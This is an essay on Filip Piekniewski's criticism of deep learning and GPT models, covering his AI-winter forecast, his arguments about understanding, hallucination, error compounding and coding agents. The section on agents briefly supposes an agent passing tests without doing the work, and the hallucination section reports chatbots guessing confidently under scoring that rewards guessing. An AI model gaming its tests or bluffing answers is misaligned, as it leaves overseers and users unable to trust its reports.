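# Filip Piekniewski on GPT models, ChatGPT and large language models

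## Who Piekniewski is and what he believed before GPT-2

Filip Piekniewski (Piękniewski in Polish) is a computer-vision researcher and engineer in San Diego, California. He became known in 2018 for predicting an "AI winter", a period in which funding for artificial intelligence and interest in it collapse after promises go unmet. He was criticizing deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data. Nine months later the company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that writes text, and Piekniewski began criticizing language models too, on his blog and on Twitter (now X). He held that GPT-2 understood nothing of what it wrote, that machine-learning systems suit only jobs where mistakes do little harm, and that OpenAI's finances were part of a bubble. His early work in vision and robotics explains much of what he later said about text.

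### From neural networks to shops without cashiers

Piękniewski's home page lists the doctoral thesis he defended at Warsaw University on 1 April 2009 and papers on neural networks going back to 2004. None of the listed work concerns language. The early papers deal with ordinary layered networks and Hopfield networks, which store patterns and recall them from partial cues. He later moved to spiking networks, whose units exchange brief pulses much as nerve cells do.

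In a blog post on what he calls the "no bullshit" approach to AI, Piekniewski describes the rest of his career as a series of disappointments. He liked connectionism (the idea that complex computation can emerge from many simple connected units) before it was fashionable, got bored with it, spent some years on models closer to the brain, and ended up "disillusioned". Robotics disillusioned him too. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, then awarded a grant for what he named the predictive vision model. He led that project at Brain Corporation, a San Diego company.

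The model has more in common with GPT-2 than his later sarcasm would suggest. *Unsupervised Learning from Continuous Video in a Scalable Predictive Recurrent Network* (Piekniewski, Laurent and colleagues, 2016) starts from a paradox stated by the roboticist Hans Moravec in 1988, that computers easily reach adult level at checkers or intelligence tests, yet struggle with the perception and movement of a one-year-old. So the team picked a task that a one-year-old might manage, tracking a moving object. Their network consists of many similar small units. Each unit compresses a piece of the video signal and predicts what that piece will look like a moment later. The units learn from their prediction errors, so nobody has to label the video. They also pass context to their neighbours and to the layers below them. A separate readout, which does need some labelled examples, marks where the object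 is.

The tracker matched or beat the best existing ones. Piekniewski's *Predictive Vision Model* (2017), the slides for a February talk, reports results for three targets (a green ball, a stop sign and a face) on three measures of accuracy. With enough training, the model came out ahead on all nine comparisons. He also fed the model's predictions back to it as input, which produced what he called "recurrent dreams", a continuation of the video that the model generated itself. GPT-2 generates text in much the same way, with words in place of video frames. In the same slides he argued that whoever predicts a phenomenon well has a good model of it, and the last two items of his research plan were both to scale up. He therefore cannot have thought prediction a bad way to learn, but he believed the model had to predict physical reality as a camera records it.

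By the time of that talk he had moved to Koh Young Research America, part of a firm that makes inspection machines for electronics, and his experience there shows in his writing. Andrew Ng, a well-known machine-learning researcher and entrepreneur, had presented a deep-learning system that could spot a faulty solder pad. In *AI winter*, an October update to the post that had made his name, Piekniewski (2018) called the demonstration "rather comical". He wrote that existing machines already scan large circuit boards, reconstruct the inspected part in three dimensions within fractions of a second, and check each joint against a set of defined defects.

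He next worked at Accel Robotics, a startup that builds cashierless shops, where cameras and software work out what a customer has taken. In *AI update, late 2019*, Piekniewski (2019) described the product as partly autonomous, involving a lot of visual perception, and "quite doable" with the technology of the day. He chose the field partly because a wrong bill can be corrected afterwards.

So Piekniewski earned his living from AI while he criticized its publicity. His work in the field gives weight to what he says about the gap between a demonstration and a working product, but it also gives him a commercial stake. In *Ai mid 2021. Self driving car meets reality*, Piekniewski (2021) forecast that AI had a high chance of replacing cashiers but would not replace drivers any time soon, and a few lines later he announced his own company's pilot projects. The forecast may be sincere, but it also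 helped promote his company.

### The "AI winter" post of May 2018

Piekniewski published *AI winter is well on its way* on 28 May 2018. VentureBeat (2018), a technology news site, ran a lightly edited version. By his own count, the original drew nearly a quarter of a million views in about five months, and Bloomberg, Forbes and the BBC picked it up. Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* presents him as a critic who says deep learning has slowed down.

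He began with the mood of the field. He thought famous researchers had gone quiet, and he counted Ng's tweets to show it. They fell from 0.802 a day in 2016 to 0.263 a day in the first months of 2018. This is thin evidence, because the same table shows Ng's rate also dropping to 0.320 in 2015, just before his busiest year.

Piekniewski's more serious argument was about scaling, which means improving a model by giving it more data, more computing power and more parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the deep-learning boom in image recognition, had about 60 million parameters. Piekniewski asked whether networks a thousand times larger were a thousand times as capable, or even a hundred times. To answer this, he used an OpenAI chart showing how much computing power well-known systems had used. Image classifiers had stopped improving much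 by the time they used a hundred times AlexNet's computing power. The systems that used far more, such as DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, played games, and a game simulator can produce as much training data as anyone wants. He concluded that extra computing power helps little without at least ten times more data, and that in practice only simulated games provide that much.

There are two problems with this. First, the image classifiers had levelled off on ImageNet, a photograph-labelling contest that Piekniewski himself called "effectively solved", which left little room for a larger network to score higher. He and his colleagues had warned in the 2016 paper that a benchmark loses its value as scores approach the maximum. Second, he did not account for text. The web holds an enormous amount of it, and a program that learns by predicting the next word needs no human labels, just as his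 own vision model needed none for its video.

Self-driving cars took up the largest part of the post, because there deep learning had to work in the real world and failure would be hardest to hide. California's records for 2017 showed that Nvidia's test car could not drive ten miles without a human having to take over. Tesla had promised a coast-to-coast drive without human help but had not delivered it. Worst of all, an Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in Arizona that March. Piekniewski read the preliminary report by US accident investigators and noticed that the software had spent seconds deciding whether it saw a pedestrian, a bicycle or a vehicle, when it should have avoided hitting whatever it was. He argued that a human driver swerves by reflex and only afterwards puts into words what happened. Hardly anyone can describe such skills, so engineers neither measure them nor train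 for them.

This holds up well as evidence about cars in 2018. It supports a general AI winter only if the rest of AI depended on the cars, which he mostly assumed rather than argued. He also gave no date, comparing an AI winter to a stock-market crash that is almost certain to come but impossible to time, and he wrote that he had "no idea" how deep it would be. In the October update he added that hype lags behind events, so sold-out conferences did not count against him. This makes his forecast hard to refute, though he conceded in May 2021 that the collapse was taking longer than he had expected.

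In the post's only sentence on language, Piekniewski wrote that translation by neural networks was a big effort at the web search companies and took all the computing power it could get, and that Google Translate was still bad, though arguably better than before. VentureBeat cut the complaint about Google Translate. In his 2017 slides, a year before the post, he had listed machine translation and speech recognition among the things deep learning had improved. So he had no worked-out case against language models before GPT-2, and the one he made later carried over from his arguments about vision and driving.

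### How a language model works

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives every possible next word a probability. More precisely, it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text "The driver stopped at the red", a model might give "light" a probability of 0.80, "sign" 0.10 and "line" 0.02, with the remaining 0.08 shared among the other words in its vocabulary. The program produces all its text by picking a word according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. If it picks "light" and then gives "and" a probability of 0.25, the chance of the continuation "light and" is 0.80 × 0.25, or 0.20.

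Training sets the probabilities. The program predicts the hidden next word in real text, and its penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave the correct word. The penalty is about 0.22 if that word is "light" and about 2.30 if it is "sign". After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer". A transformer is a network design, published by Google researchers in 2017, in which the model calculates for each word how much weight to give each of the other words available to it. OpenAI trained GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on the text of about eight million web pages.

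Researchers often score such models by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among. In the example above, the two words had probabilities of 0.80 and 0.25. Their geometric mean is about 0.45, and the perplexity is one divided by that, or about 2.2. A perfect score is 1. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* gives figures for LAMBADA, a test in which the next word depends on a long passage before it. People score between 1 and 2, the best earlier program had scored 99, and GPT-2 scored 8.6. This was a very large gain for a single model, on a measure that had plenty of room for improvement. The image-recognition chart on which Piekniewski had based his case against scaling showed no gain of this kind.

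GPT-2 only continued text. If given a question, it might well produce five more, since lists of questions are common on the web. For ChatGPT, released in 2022, OpenAI added training on human feedback. People first wrote good answers to sample requests, and the model learned to imitate those answers. Next, people ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and a second network, the reward model, learned to give higher scores to the answers people ranked higher. In the usual formula, if one answer scores one point above another, the chance that a person prefers it is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. OpenAI then adjusted the language model so that its answers earned higher scores, with a penalty for changing too much from its starting point. The model still generated text one word at a time, but with different probabilities for each word.

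### The models and his posts, by date

- 28 May 2018: *AI winter is well on its way*.
- 29 October 2018: the first update to it.
- February 2019: OpenAI announces GPT-2 and holds back the full version, citing possible misuse.
- 30 May 2019: Piekniewski (2019), in *AI circus, mid 2019 update*, comments on GPT-2 and on OpenAI's turn to profit.
- November 2019: OpenAI releases the largest GPT-2, the event that leads *AI Monthly Digest #15* (2019).
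- 18 November 2019: *AI update, late 2019*, with his harshest words on GPT-2.
- Later that month: *The musings of a transformer*, an article that he had GPT-2 write from samples of his own posts.
- April 2020: *DeflAition* (2020), in which he turns first to OpenAI.
- 28 May 2020: OpenAI presents GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, two years to the day after the "AI winter" post.
- 12 May 2021: *Ai mid 2021*.
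- After May 2021: *Farcical Self-Delusion*, on Tesla's driving software.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4.

GPT-3 had roughly 2,900 times as many parameters as AlexNet, so it was what Piekniewski had asked about in 2018. Yet when he surveyed the field in May 2021, a year after GPT-3 appeared, self-driving cars were still the test that mattered to him. He discussed Tesla, Waymo, Uber, radiology and a visual puzzle about telling same from different, but did not mention any language models.

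Piekniewski was also the guest on the last 2019 episode of the podcast Data Science at Home, which reviewed the year's AI claims. He argued on Twitter too, but his blog posts include only a few signs of this, such as a poll on whether readers wanted an article by GPT-2 (they split evenly) and a complaint that his view of laser sensors "rarely comes across correctly in short twitter exchanges". The dated posts in the list stop eighteen months before ChatGPT, so anyone who applies them to ChatGPT or GPT-4 is extending arguments he made about GPT-2 and cars.

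## Why he says text models do not understand

In November 2019 Piekniewski called GPT-2 "yet another gibberish manufacturing machine that understands nothing of what it generates". He was mocking OpenAI's decision to hold back the full model for fear of misuse. An outsider, Aaron Gokaslan, had rebuilt and published the model, and OpenAI had then released the original. No disaster had followed, and Piekniewski's explanation was that a producer of gibberish cannot do much damage.

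Piekniewski showed no sample of the model's writing and ran no test. For evidence he referred readers to Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of deep learning, who had attacked GPT-2 at length. The word "gibberish" was already hard to defend, since a program that produced gibberish could not have made GPT-2's large gain on the LAMBADA prediction test. The charge that the model understood nothing is more serious, because a program might write fluently without understanding what its words refer to. Piekniewski gave his reasons for this charge mainly in the "no bullshit" post of June 2020, where he was writing about pictures.

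Piekniewski never defined understanding. He came closest in May 2021, when he listed what the software in self-driving cars fails to grasp about a street: who is acting, what can move and what is fixed, what people intend, and what causes what. So by understanding he meant roughly a working model of a situation, good enough to predict what happens next. He thought machines could in principle have one. In the June 2020 post he insisted that a neural network is ordinary code on an ordinary computer, then sketched the kind of network that might one day have common sense.

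### The cat in the sketch

To train an image classifier, people label many photographs, and an algorithm adjusts the network until it predicts the labels. Piekniewski argued that such a network learns only what correlates with each label in the data. If it was trained only on real, furry cats, it will not recognize a clay figure of a cat or even a sketch of one. It also does not learn what a cat can do or how a cat relates to its surroundings, because it can predict the label without this information.

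Adding a few clay cats to the photographs may not help. A network has a limited number of weights (parameters), and training uses them for whatever lowers the average penalty most. Suppose one picture in 100,000 shows a clay cat, and a special feature for clay cats would raise the probability of the right label on that picture from 0.01 to 0.99. With the logarithmic penalty that language models also use, this feature lowers the penalty by about 4.6 on that picture, but by only 0.000046 on average over the whole collection. A feature that raises the probability of the right label from 0.90 to 0.91 on every picture lowers the average penalty by 0.011, about 240 times as much. If the network has room for only one of the two features, it will learn the second.

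His prediction about sketches soon failed as a claim about neural networks in general. In 2021 OpenAI published CLIP, a network that learned by matching pictures from the web with their captions. It recognized more than twice as many sketches as a standard classifier that did equally well on ordinary photographs. Piekniewski could fairly answer that the web is full of captioned drawings, so the training data included sketches, but that makes his claim much weaker. The failure he described came from training on a narrow collection of photographs with one-word labels, and training on a broader collection with richer descriptions greatly reduced it.

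### Why more examples might not help

In December 2021, Piekniewski put the complaint in more general terms while writing about Tesla's driving software. He called current AI statistical at its core and "short tailed", meaning that its designers treat each category of thing in the world as a compact cloud of examples that a fixed model can approximate. He thought this assumption was wrong from the start because the world has a long tail of situations that are each rare but together common.

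He gave the mathematics behind this in a Twitter thread of 16 August 2022, which the blog post *some statistical problems with ai* (2022) reproduces. When values follow a bell curve, the typical error in estimating their average from a sample shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so a hundred times more data makes the estimate ten times better. A Pareto distribution has a much fatter tail. In its simplest form, no value is below 1 and the chance of a value above x is 1/x^α, so a smaller α means a fatter tail. If α is 1.5, the true average is 3, but the error shrinks only with the cube root of the number of draws, and the same tenfold improvement takes a thousand times more data. If α is 1 or less, there is no finite average. Piekniewski also mentioned the Cauchy distribution, which has no average, and where the mean of a million draws varies as widely as a single draw.

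He then asked readers to imagine every image that might count as a "corner case" for a self-driving car, meaning a rare situation its designers did not foresee. If these images have a fat-tailed distribution over a huge number of dimensions, the next corner case will almost certainly look unlike any earlier one, however many the company has collected. On that assumption, he wrote, the "just need more data" mantra is "dead on arrival".

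The argument depends heavily on this assumption, and Piekniewski was open about that. His only support for it was that the industry had struggled for years. He also concluded more than the mathematics proves. A sample that is no use for estimating an average can still be used to estimate other quantities. The median of 10,000 draws from a standard Cauchy distribution typically falls within about 0.02 of the true centre, even though the mean of the same draws is useless. How much a learner can learn from rare cases therefore depends on what it tries to estimate from them.

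Piekniewski went on to argue, similarly, that people cope with corner cases by working out the mechanism that produces events, rather than treating events as draws from a distribution. A driver who has never seen a sofa fall off a truck still has a fair idea of how it will tumble. He thought AI had barely begun to do this, but added that "self-supervised state-predicting networks" were probably the right direction. Self-supervised networks learn without human labels. GPT-2 also learned this way, but it predicted the next word, while Piekniewski wanted networks to predict the next state of a physical system. The question is then whether a program can learn how the world works from what people have written about it, but he did not discuss text in the thread.

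### Knowledge that has no words

The last part of his argument concerns common sense. In the June 2020 post he compared neural networks with symbolic systems, which are programs that follow explicit rules. Networks can handle messy data but are opaque, while symbolic systems are exact but need somebody to state the problem in formal logic, and people cannot state most of what they know. He cited the failure of Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand as a vast set of logical statements.

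Marcus proposed combining the two, which engineers were already doing. In a self-driving car of that time, a network detected the stop sign and hand-written rules determined the car's response. Piekniewski did not object to this in a commercial product, but he doubted that it would ever yield common sense. He thinks people have words for only a small fraction of the symbols they use. When people look at a scene, they also keep track of which object a shadow belongs to, which side of an outline is the object and which the background, and whether a pile of things is about to topple. Hardly anyone has names for these judgements, so nobody labels data with them, and neither the network nor the rules include them.

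He also complained that the rules in such a hybrid never correct the perception. For example, the network might report two traffic signals that face the same way but show conflicting lights. The rules may establish that this is impossible, but the network does not reprocess its input or learn from the contradiction. He wrote that brains resolve such conflicts all the time. He wanted a single system that forms its own symbols, reasons with them and uses the result to change what it perceives. It would have to learn from input that unfolds over time, because physics is observable in how things change.

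### Carrying the argument over to text

Piekniewski applied only his conclusion, that the models do not understand, to text. His points about the cat, neglected rare features, fat-tailed corner cases and wordless symbols all come from his writing on vision and driving. Anyone who uses them against GPT-2 or its successors is extending his argument, and some of them extend to text better than others.

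The point about correlation applies almost unchanged to language models, since they learn whatever helps them predict the next word. But the next word carries far more information than a label. A network can't learn what cats do from a photograph labelled "cat". A model can better predict what follows "She left the glass at the edge of the shelf, and the cat" if it has learned something about cats, glasses and gravity. One can still argue that the model has learned only facts about words, but that is a different objection from Piekniewski's complaint about the cat, which was that the data lacked the information.

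His argument about rare features depends on a shortage of weights, so it weakens as models grow. GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many weights as GPT-2. Text also has a long tail of rare names, odd requests and situations nobody has described, but he gives no reason in his thread to think it is the hopeless Cauchy kind.

The argument about wordless knowledge is stronger when applied to text models. If people can express only a small part of what they know in symbols, a model that learns from text alone gets only that part. Philosophers and cognitive scientists discuss this as a problem of grounding, the link between words and the things they refer to. People learn many words from other words, but they draw on experience to do it. Someone who has never seen an okapi could pick one out from the description "a brown animal, shaped a little like a giraffe, with striped legs" because they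 have seen brown, stripes and legs. A text-only model has no such experience to start from.

One reply is that developers no longer train language models on prediction alone. In *LLMs are not just statistical pattern matchers*, scychan (2025) points to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers or actions and receives a reward when they succeed. Elon Musk's company xAI used half of the computing power for training its Grok 4 model on this. A model trained this way discovers sequences of actions that never appeared in its training text, and the rewards tie its words to consequences. scychan regards this as meaningful grounding, but still sees much validity in the argument by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller that a system cannot learn meaning from the form of language alone. scychan also accepts that current models lack grounding "in fundamental ways" compared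 with people.

That also seems about right as an answer to Piekniewski. A model that gets a reward when its program runs has a link to something outside text, but the link is to a computer, and he was asking for one to shadows and falling objects. Many current models also take in images and video, which brings them closer still to what he asked for and makes "text model" a less accurate name for them.

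Piekniewski also came close to explaining why prediction took off with text before it did with video. In June 2020, several years after his own predictive vision model, he wrote that it was "not clear at all" what it means to predict a video frame well. A simple pixel-by-pixel comparison may score a grey blur above a predicted frame that is right in every detail but sits one pixel too far to the left. He concluded that researchers had to rethink what such a network should optimize. Text hardly has this problem. The vocabulary is finite, one word actually came next, and training penalizes the model according to the probability it gave that word. The method he had worked on for years was therefore much easier to apply to text, which he thought less informative than video.

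### What he said about GPT-3 and ChatGPT

Piekniewski's June 2020 post did not mention GPT-3, which OpenAI had presented shortly before. In *AI Update, Late 2020*, Piekniewski (2020) called the year a "dumpster fire" and covered failed startups, robot dogs, Tesla and a protein-folding program, but no language models. The May 2021 survey does not cover them either.

This is a strange omission for someone who had ridiculed GPT-2 a year earlier. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the writer Gwern described GPT-3 as the largest neural network yet trained, by more than a factor of ten, and was surprised that the extra size had not run into diminishing returns. Piekniewski had been predicting diminishing returns since 2018, so this directly challenged his view. His closest response came in May 2021, when he warned readers not to believe blindly that deep learning would solve everything "with just more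 data and compute".

His comments on other systems in the late-2020 post suggest how he might have treated GPT-3. Piekniewski cited a camera system that mistook a referee's bald head for the football, and concluded from such mistakes that AI in general has a "very rudimentary understanding of reality". An error by one ball-tracker is slim evidence about translation programs or language models. He was more generous about AlphaFold, the protein-folding program from Google-owned DeepMind, which he welcomed as progress on something useful, though he said he was no expert. But he doubted that DeepMind had solved the problem, because protein folding in general appears to be NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. This does not follow, because a program that predicts the structures of proteins found in nature need not handle every possible chain of amino acids. He reasoned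 similarly about corner cases, inferring from the difficulty of covering every possible case that a system would fail to handle the ones that occur.

The Twitter thread of August 2022, three months before ChatGPT, is his latest known statement on how AI systems learn. There are no known comments by him on ChatGPT, GPT-4 or any later model, and no known admission that language models surprised him. He may well have made some, since he often argued on Twitter, but his only known judgment of a GPT model's understanding is the one about GPT-2.

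### The Riemann hypothesis

One of Piekniewski's claims is specific enough to check against later events. In a table in his June 2020 post, he rated neural networks "not very good for generating symbolic relations and solving symbolic problems". He credited expert systems with solving symbolic problems once someone had formalized them.

Mathematical problems are among the most symbolic there are. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, Anthropic's language model, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Alpöge guided the approach, but he said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted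 him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

Piekniewski could defend his view by pointing out that Lean's checker is a symbolic system, and that he had expected combinations of networks and symbolic systems to do well in narrow domains. He made a similar argument in 2019, when OpenAI showed a robot hand that solved a Rubik's cube. He was unimpressed, partly because a conventional symbolic program had worked out the moves and the neural network had only turned the cube.

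The defence fails if one divides the credit in the same way here. Alpöge and Claude came up with the steps, and Lean's checker confirmed that each one followed from those before. By Alpöge's account, Claude was well ahead by the end. In Piekniewski's scheme, a symbolic engine solves the problem after a mathematician trained in formal logic has written it down, and he joked that such mathematicians were nearly extinct. Here the neural network did much of the solving and the symbolic program checked the work. His complaint about missing feedback doesn't apply to this kind of hybrid either, because a language model can read the checker's error messages and rewrite the faulty step, and a developer can use the checker's results as rewards in training.

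So he was wrong about symbolic problems, at least as a lasting limit on neural networks. The proof has little effect on his argument about common sense. Piekniewski could accept the proof and still say that Claude does not know what a cat is. A prime number has no physical properties, and mathematicians can start from its definition alone, so a lack of physical grounding should matter less in mathematics than in any other field.

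### Mirrors and shadows

He did propose ways to find out whether a machine understands physical scenes. In the June 2020 post Piekniewski told researchers to forget the usual benchmarks and set their networks humbler visual tasks:

- add colour to a black-and-white photograph
- fill in a missing part of a picture
- find where the light in a scene comes from
- notice an object whose shadow falls the wrong way
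- detect a mirror
- decide whether a picture contains an axis about which it is reflected, as a photograph of a lake may

The first two tasks need no new labels, because any colour photograph already contains the answer. He warned, though, that a network can produce colours that look good but have nothing to do with the real ones. For the other tasks, he suggested generating pictures with rendering software. He thought no network could cheat on the reflection task by matching low-level features, and he was "pretty certain" that every leading vision network of the day would fail miserably at it. He planned to try it himself but reported no result in his surveys of December 2020 and May 2021.

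The tasks are well chosen in that they call for knowledge people use without putting it into words, which a text-only model should lack. But they have weaknesses as tests of understanding. A short hand-written program could find many reflections without any notion of water or glass, by flipping a picture about each possible axis and measuring how well the halves match. The year before his post, *Where Is My Mirror?* (2019), by Xin Yang and colleagues, presented a deep network that outlines mirrors in photographs. It learned from about 3,000 labelled pictures. Success at that task does not prove that a network grasps the geometry of reflection, since many mirrors have frames it could rely on instead.

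Piekniewski's shadow test rests on his doubtful claim that humans notice a wrongly lit object "rather spontaneously". Yuri Ostrovsky, Patrick Cavanagh and Pawan Sinha tested this in *Perceiving illumination inconsistencies in scenes* (2005). Viewers were remarkably insensitive to such errors, both in artificial displays and in doctored photographs of real scenes, so a machine that missed a false shadow would be making a mistake that people make too.

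In May 2021 Piekniewski added a harder case, citing research in which deep networks could not learn to tell whether two shapes were the same unless the shapes resembled the training pictures almost pixel for pixel. He called this limit "rather fundamental". Sameness is a better test than the mirrors because it is a relation between shapes, which no single patch of the picture contains. But his doubts about such relations were mostly about convolutional networks, the standard design for images at the time, which build up a picture from small neighbouring patches. GPT models are transformers, which compare words with one another directly, so a weakness in how convolutional networks handle relations is poor evidence that language models must share it.

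## Made-up facts, errors and practical uses

Piekniewski showed his readers GPT-2's writing only once, in late November 2019, when he fed bits of his old posts to a website that ran the model and published the output as *The musings of a transformer*. The article opens with a study of Uber and public safety, moves on to public transport, and then describes SpaceX launching small satellites to make space safer. It goes on to discuss robots as an art form, computer vision, and a coin toss in which "we do not know the value of the value of the coin". GPT-2's closing remark, which sounds like Piekniewski, is that a network trained to understand language would be expected to produce gibberish, "and that is precisely what has happened".

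This is a loose test because he did not explain how many pieces he had used or whether he had joined several outputs together, so some of the jumps may be his own doing. The fault was real, though, and already documented. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the post that announced GPT-2, listed "unnatural topic switching" among the model's failures, along with repetition and descriptions of fires burning under water. OpenAI said about half the samples were reasonable on familiar topics such as Brexit, and warned of worse results on technical topics, which would include most of those on Piekniewski's blog.

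The most telling sentence in GPT-2's text reads well but cites a paper that doesn't seem to exist. It traces the interest in computer vision to a "seminal" 2004 work by LeCun and others, supposedly called "Learning to distinguish images of cars from images of other objects". Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, did publish work on object recognition in 2004, with Fu Jie Huang and Léon Bottou, using photographs of toys that included cars. GPT-2 had produced a plausible author, year and subject, but a false title. A fluent statement by a model that is false or made up is now called a hallucination.

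Piekniewski did not comment on the citation, and there is no known remark by him on hallucination in ChatGPT. His closest comment is a general one in *Ai Reflections*, an undated post, where he calls reliance on correlation the "fatal weakness" of current AI because a model that relies on it can be right very often but "for all the wrong reasons". The invented paper fits that description well, since its parts go together but nothing ties them to a real document.

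### Why models make things up

Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and colleagues ran a very similar test on newer models in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and each gave a convincing but wrong answer.

The first part of their explanation concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as a stranger's birthday. A model can learn spelling from millions of examples, but it can learn a birthday only by seeing it. The number of facts that appear exactly once in the training text helps estimate how many never appear. Kalai and his colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model fresh from that training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Better grounding would not help much here, because even a lifetime's experience of the physical world doesn't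 let a person work out the title of Kalai's dissertation, though a person would probably admit to not knowing it.

The second part explains why chatbots seldom admit they don't know. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining. The proposed remedy is to set a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points. A model that is 60% sure can then expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6, points from answering, so it does better to abstain and score zero.

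In figures OpenAI published alongside the paper, its o4-mini model got 24% of a set of short factual questions right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got only 22% right, but it declined to answer about half the questions and got 26% wrong. Ordinary scoring puts the older model ahead. If each error loses a point, the older model scores −51 per hundred questions and the newer one −4. In November 2025 the testing firm Artificial Analysis applied a penalty of this kind to 6,000 difficult questions, and only three of the models in its first results scored above zero. Stronger models have come out since, but developers can still trade wrong answers for refusals, which is worth doing wherever a wrong answer is worse than no answer.

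### What an error costs

In his "no bullshit" post of June 2020, Piekniewski advised anyone building a business on machine learning to assume that the model will be wrong a few percent of the time. If the data are so regular that the model won't make errors, he argued, a simpler method would probably do. He said the builder should then work out whether the errors average out or compound, whether they can be reversed, and how much each one costs.

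Errors average out when they fall in both directions and only the total matters. If a shop's software randomly overcharges or undercharges by a dollar on each of 10,000 bills, the day's takings will typically be off by about $100 (the square root of 10,000), or a cent per bill. The errors must be independent, and none can be enormous. Piekniewski knew the second condition well, having written an older post, *When the tail is bigger than the dog*, about distributions that defy ordinary statistical intuition.

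His own cashierless shop relied more on correcting errors afterwards. Undercharging one customer does not make up for overcharging another, but a human reviewer can correct the bill, or the customer can complain. He therefore thought that the shop could make money at 95% or 98% accuracy and did not need 99.99999%. Few customers will report being undercharged, though, so the shop has to catch those errors itself or absorb the losses.

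A self-driving car's errors compound, a crash cannot be undone, and the car will always encounter situations that were missing from its training data. He wrote that anyone with an application like that is "royally screwed", but that "no one cares" if Google's image search returns a few wrong pictures, Netflix suggests a dull film or Google Translate occasionally produces nonsense.

The rule is sensible, and it has aged better than his remarks on GPT-2, but it doesn't consider how often people make the same mistakes. A self-driving car that crashes occasionally may still be worth having if human drivers crash more. A company can also limit where a system is used. Four months after his post, Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix, in an area it had chosen and mapped. Translation is another difficult case for the rule, because many people care about nonsense on a medicine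 label. The harm an error does depends on the use, and a chatbot has too many uses for one judgment to cover them all.

### Twenty steps at 98 percent

If a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and a single failure ruins the whole task, the chance of success is pⁿ. Piekniewski did not calculate how errors compound, but the first two rows use the accuracies he gave for his shop.

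| Reliability of each step | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 67% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

LeCun has used the same formula against language models since 2023, with words in place of steps. He argues that if each word has a small chance of taking the answer off course, a long answer will almost certainly go wrong. The formula assumes that failures are independent and that nobody corrects them, and neither assumption is safe. If the failures all fell on the same 2% of tasks, the other 98% would succeed however long they were.

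Errors hardly compound when a chatbot drafts an email. The user reads the draft and corrects a mistake, such as a wrong date, before sending it. This is a good use by Piekniewski's rule, provided the user notices the mistake.

Legal citations are harder, because a brief with twenty of them, each 98% reliable, has a one-in-three chance of containing at least one that is false. Looking up a case takes only a minute or two, but filing a false citation can be expensive. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. *Why ChatGPT and Bing Chat are so good at making things up*, by the programmer and blogger Willison, had linked the growing attention to hallucination that spring to defamation complaints over ChatGPT's made-up claims about living people. People who represent themselves in court are the users least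 able to spot a false citation. Willison later quoted Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, whose October 2025 analysis of a database of court cases involving false citations called it a scandal that free or cheap AI tools had "betrayed" so many self-represented people.

So the rule works only if somebody does the checking, and Piekniewski had seen that fail in cars. In May 2019 he attacked a study that concluded drivers stay alert while Tesla's Autopilot steers. He counted at least four deaths with Autopilot and none with Cadillac's Super Cruise, which monitors whether the driver is watching the road. The comparison is weak because he did not adjust for how many cars used each system or how far they drove. But the concern also applies to text, where a reader who has seen fifty correct citations may not check the next.

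### How agents get round the arithmetic

A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs programs and reads the results in a loop. By late 2026, the strongest models often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. An agent may take hundreds of steps, so a 98% success rate per step would imply that it almost never finishes a task.

Much of the reason is that an agent can check its work before going on. Suppose each step still fails 2% of the time, but a test catches nine failures in ten, never rejects good work, and sends the agent back to try again. The chance that an accepted step is wrong drops to about 0.2%, and the chance of getting through 100 steps rises from 13% to about 82%, even though the model is no more accurate than before. Programming suits this method unusually well because a computer can run the tests in seconds and a developer can restore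 an earlier version of the code. The method fails if the agent makes the same mistake at every attempt or finds a way to pass the test without doing the work.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that agents can finish, counted in the time a skilled person would need. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it estimated that the task length at which a model succeeds half the time was about two seconds for GPT-2 and about an hour for the best model of early 2025, having doubled roughly every seven months. METR attributed the gain mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, as one would expect if correcting errors helps agents finish longer tasks. In December 2025, it estimated a length of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released the month before, with a wide margin of error.

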